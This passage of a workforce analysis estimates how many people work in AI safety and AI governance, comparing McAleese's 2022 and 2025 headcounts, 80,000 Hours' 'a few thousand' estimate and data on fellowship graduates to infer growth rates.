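| | 2022 estimate | Extrapolated to September 2025 | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 629 | 604 |
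| Non-technical | 100 | 210 | 489 |
| **Total** | **400** | **839** | **1,093** |

The technical forecast is very close. The whole shortfall comes from the non-technical forecast, as one might expect, since its growth rate was borrowed from another field. But that rate, 28%, is close to the growth of the 12 organisations in both non-technical tables. It doesn't account for new organisations or for older ones that McAleese had not listed in 2022. A quarter of 580, or 145, is therefore a reasonable guess for the number of governance staff in early 2024 at employers he had counted in 2022, but it is probably too low for the whole field.

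McAleese's own test of his 2022 model, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, looks worse. The model predicted 484 technical FTE, about 20% below the actual 604. Growing his published 2022 figure of 300 by 28% a year to 2025 gives 629, so the fitted curve behind the 484 must have started from a lower number.

### "A few thousand people"

In its February 2026 introduction to AI risk, 80,000 Hours cites McAleese's 1,100, calls it a possible undercount, and estimates that a few thousand people focus their work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. It gives no method or range for this estimate, which covers the whole field. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a similar estimate and adds that not all of these people work on systems that might seek power.

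The reason given for the undercount is that McAleese included only organisations that openly describe themselves as working on AI safety. This criticism is fair for much of the technical list but less so for the non-technical one, which includes the European AI Office, the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

The larger figure also covers more subjects. The February article discusses AI systems that escape control, small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, the welfare of AI systems, and war. A philosopher who studies whether AI systems can suffer could be counted among the few thousand without working to prevent a catastrophe. Neither article separates governance from technical work, so neither gives a figure for governance. Applying the old share of a quarter to 3,000 people would give 750, but that share dates from 2022, and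 non-technical staff make up 45% of the total in McAleese's 2025 tables.

It is also unclear which earlier figure to compare "a few thousand" with. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 people did direct work and about 800 were in complementary roles such as support. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 and covers only direct work, the field grew by about 88% a year. If it also covers complementary roles, the field grew from 1,200, or by 33% a year. The gap between these rates is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest rates calculated from McAleese's tables.

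Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment that he was fairly confident, from knowing the organisations in the field, that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people worked on misalignment. His guess includes technical researchers and covers only one kind of risk. He also said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but had not published them. Those estimates might answer some of these questions.

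### Evidence from 2026

No new headcount of the governance workforce seems to have appeared in 2026. In March, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on safety at AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight, a rough estimate that implies a few hundred at most. It leaves out the think tanks, campaign groups and governments where most governance staff work.

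In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a study based on interviews with employers and experienced professionals trying to join them, two interviewees independently asked for a public overview of the skills in the existing workforce. One worked in field-building and the other was changing careers.

A reviewer of three years of material on hiring in AI safety found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships in April 2026, and guessed that several hundred people completed them each year. The reviewer also mentions a summary of the careers of alumni from several technical and governance programmes, which suggests that around 80% stayed in AI safety, but warns that this figure may not be very reliable. If 500 people a year completed governance fellowships and 80% found jobs in the field, they would add 400 people a year, or 82% of McAleese's 489, before subtracting anyone who left. If only one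 in five did, they would add 100, or 20%.
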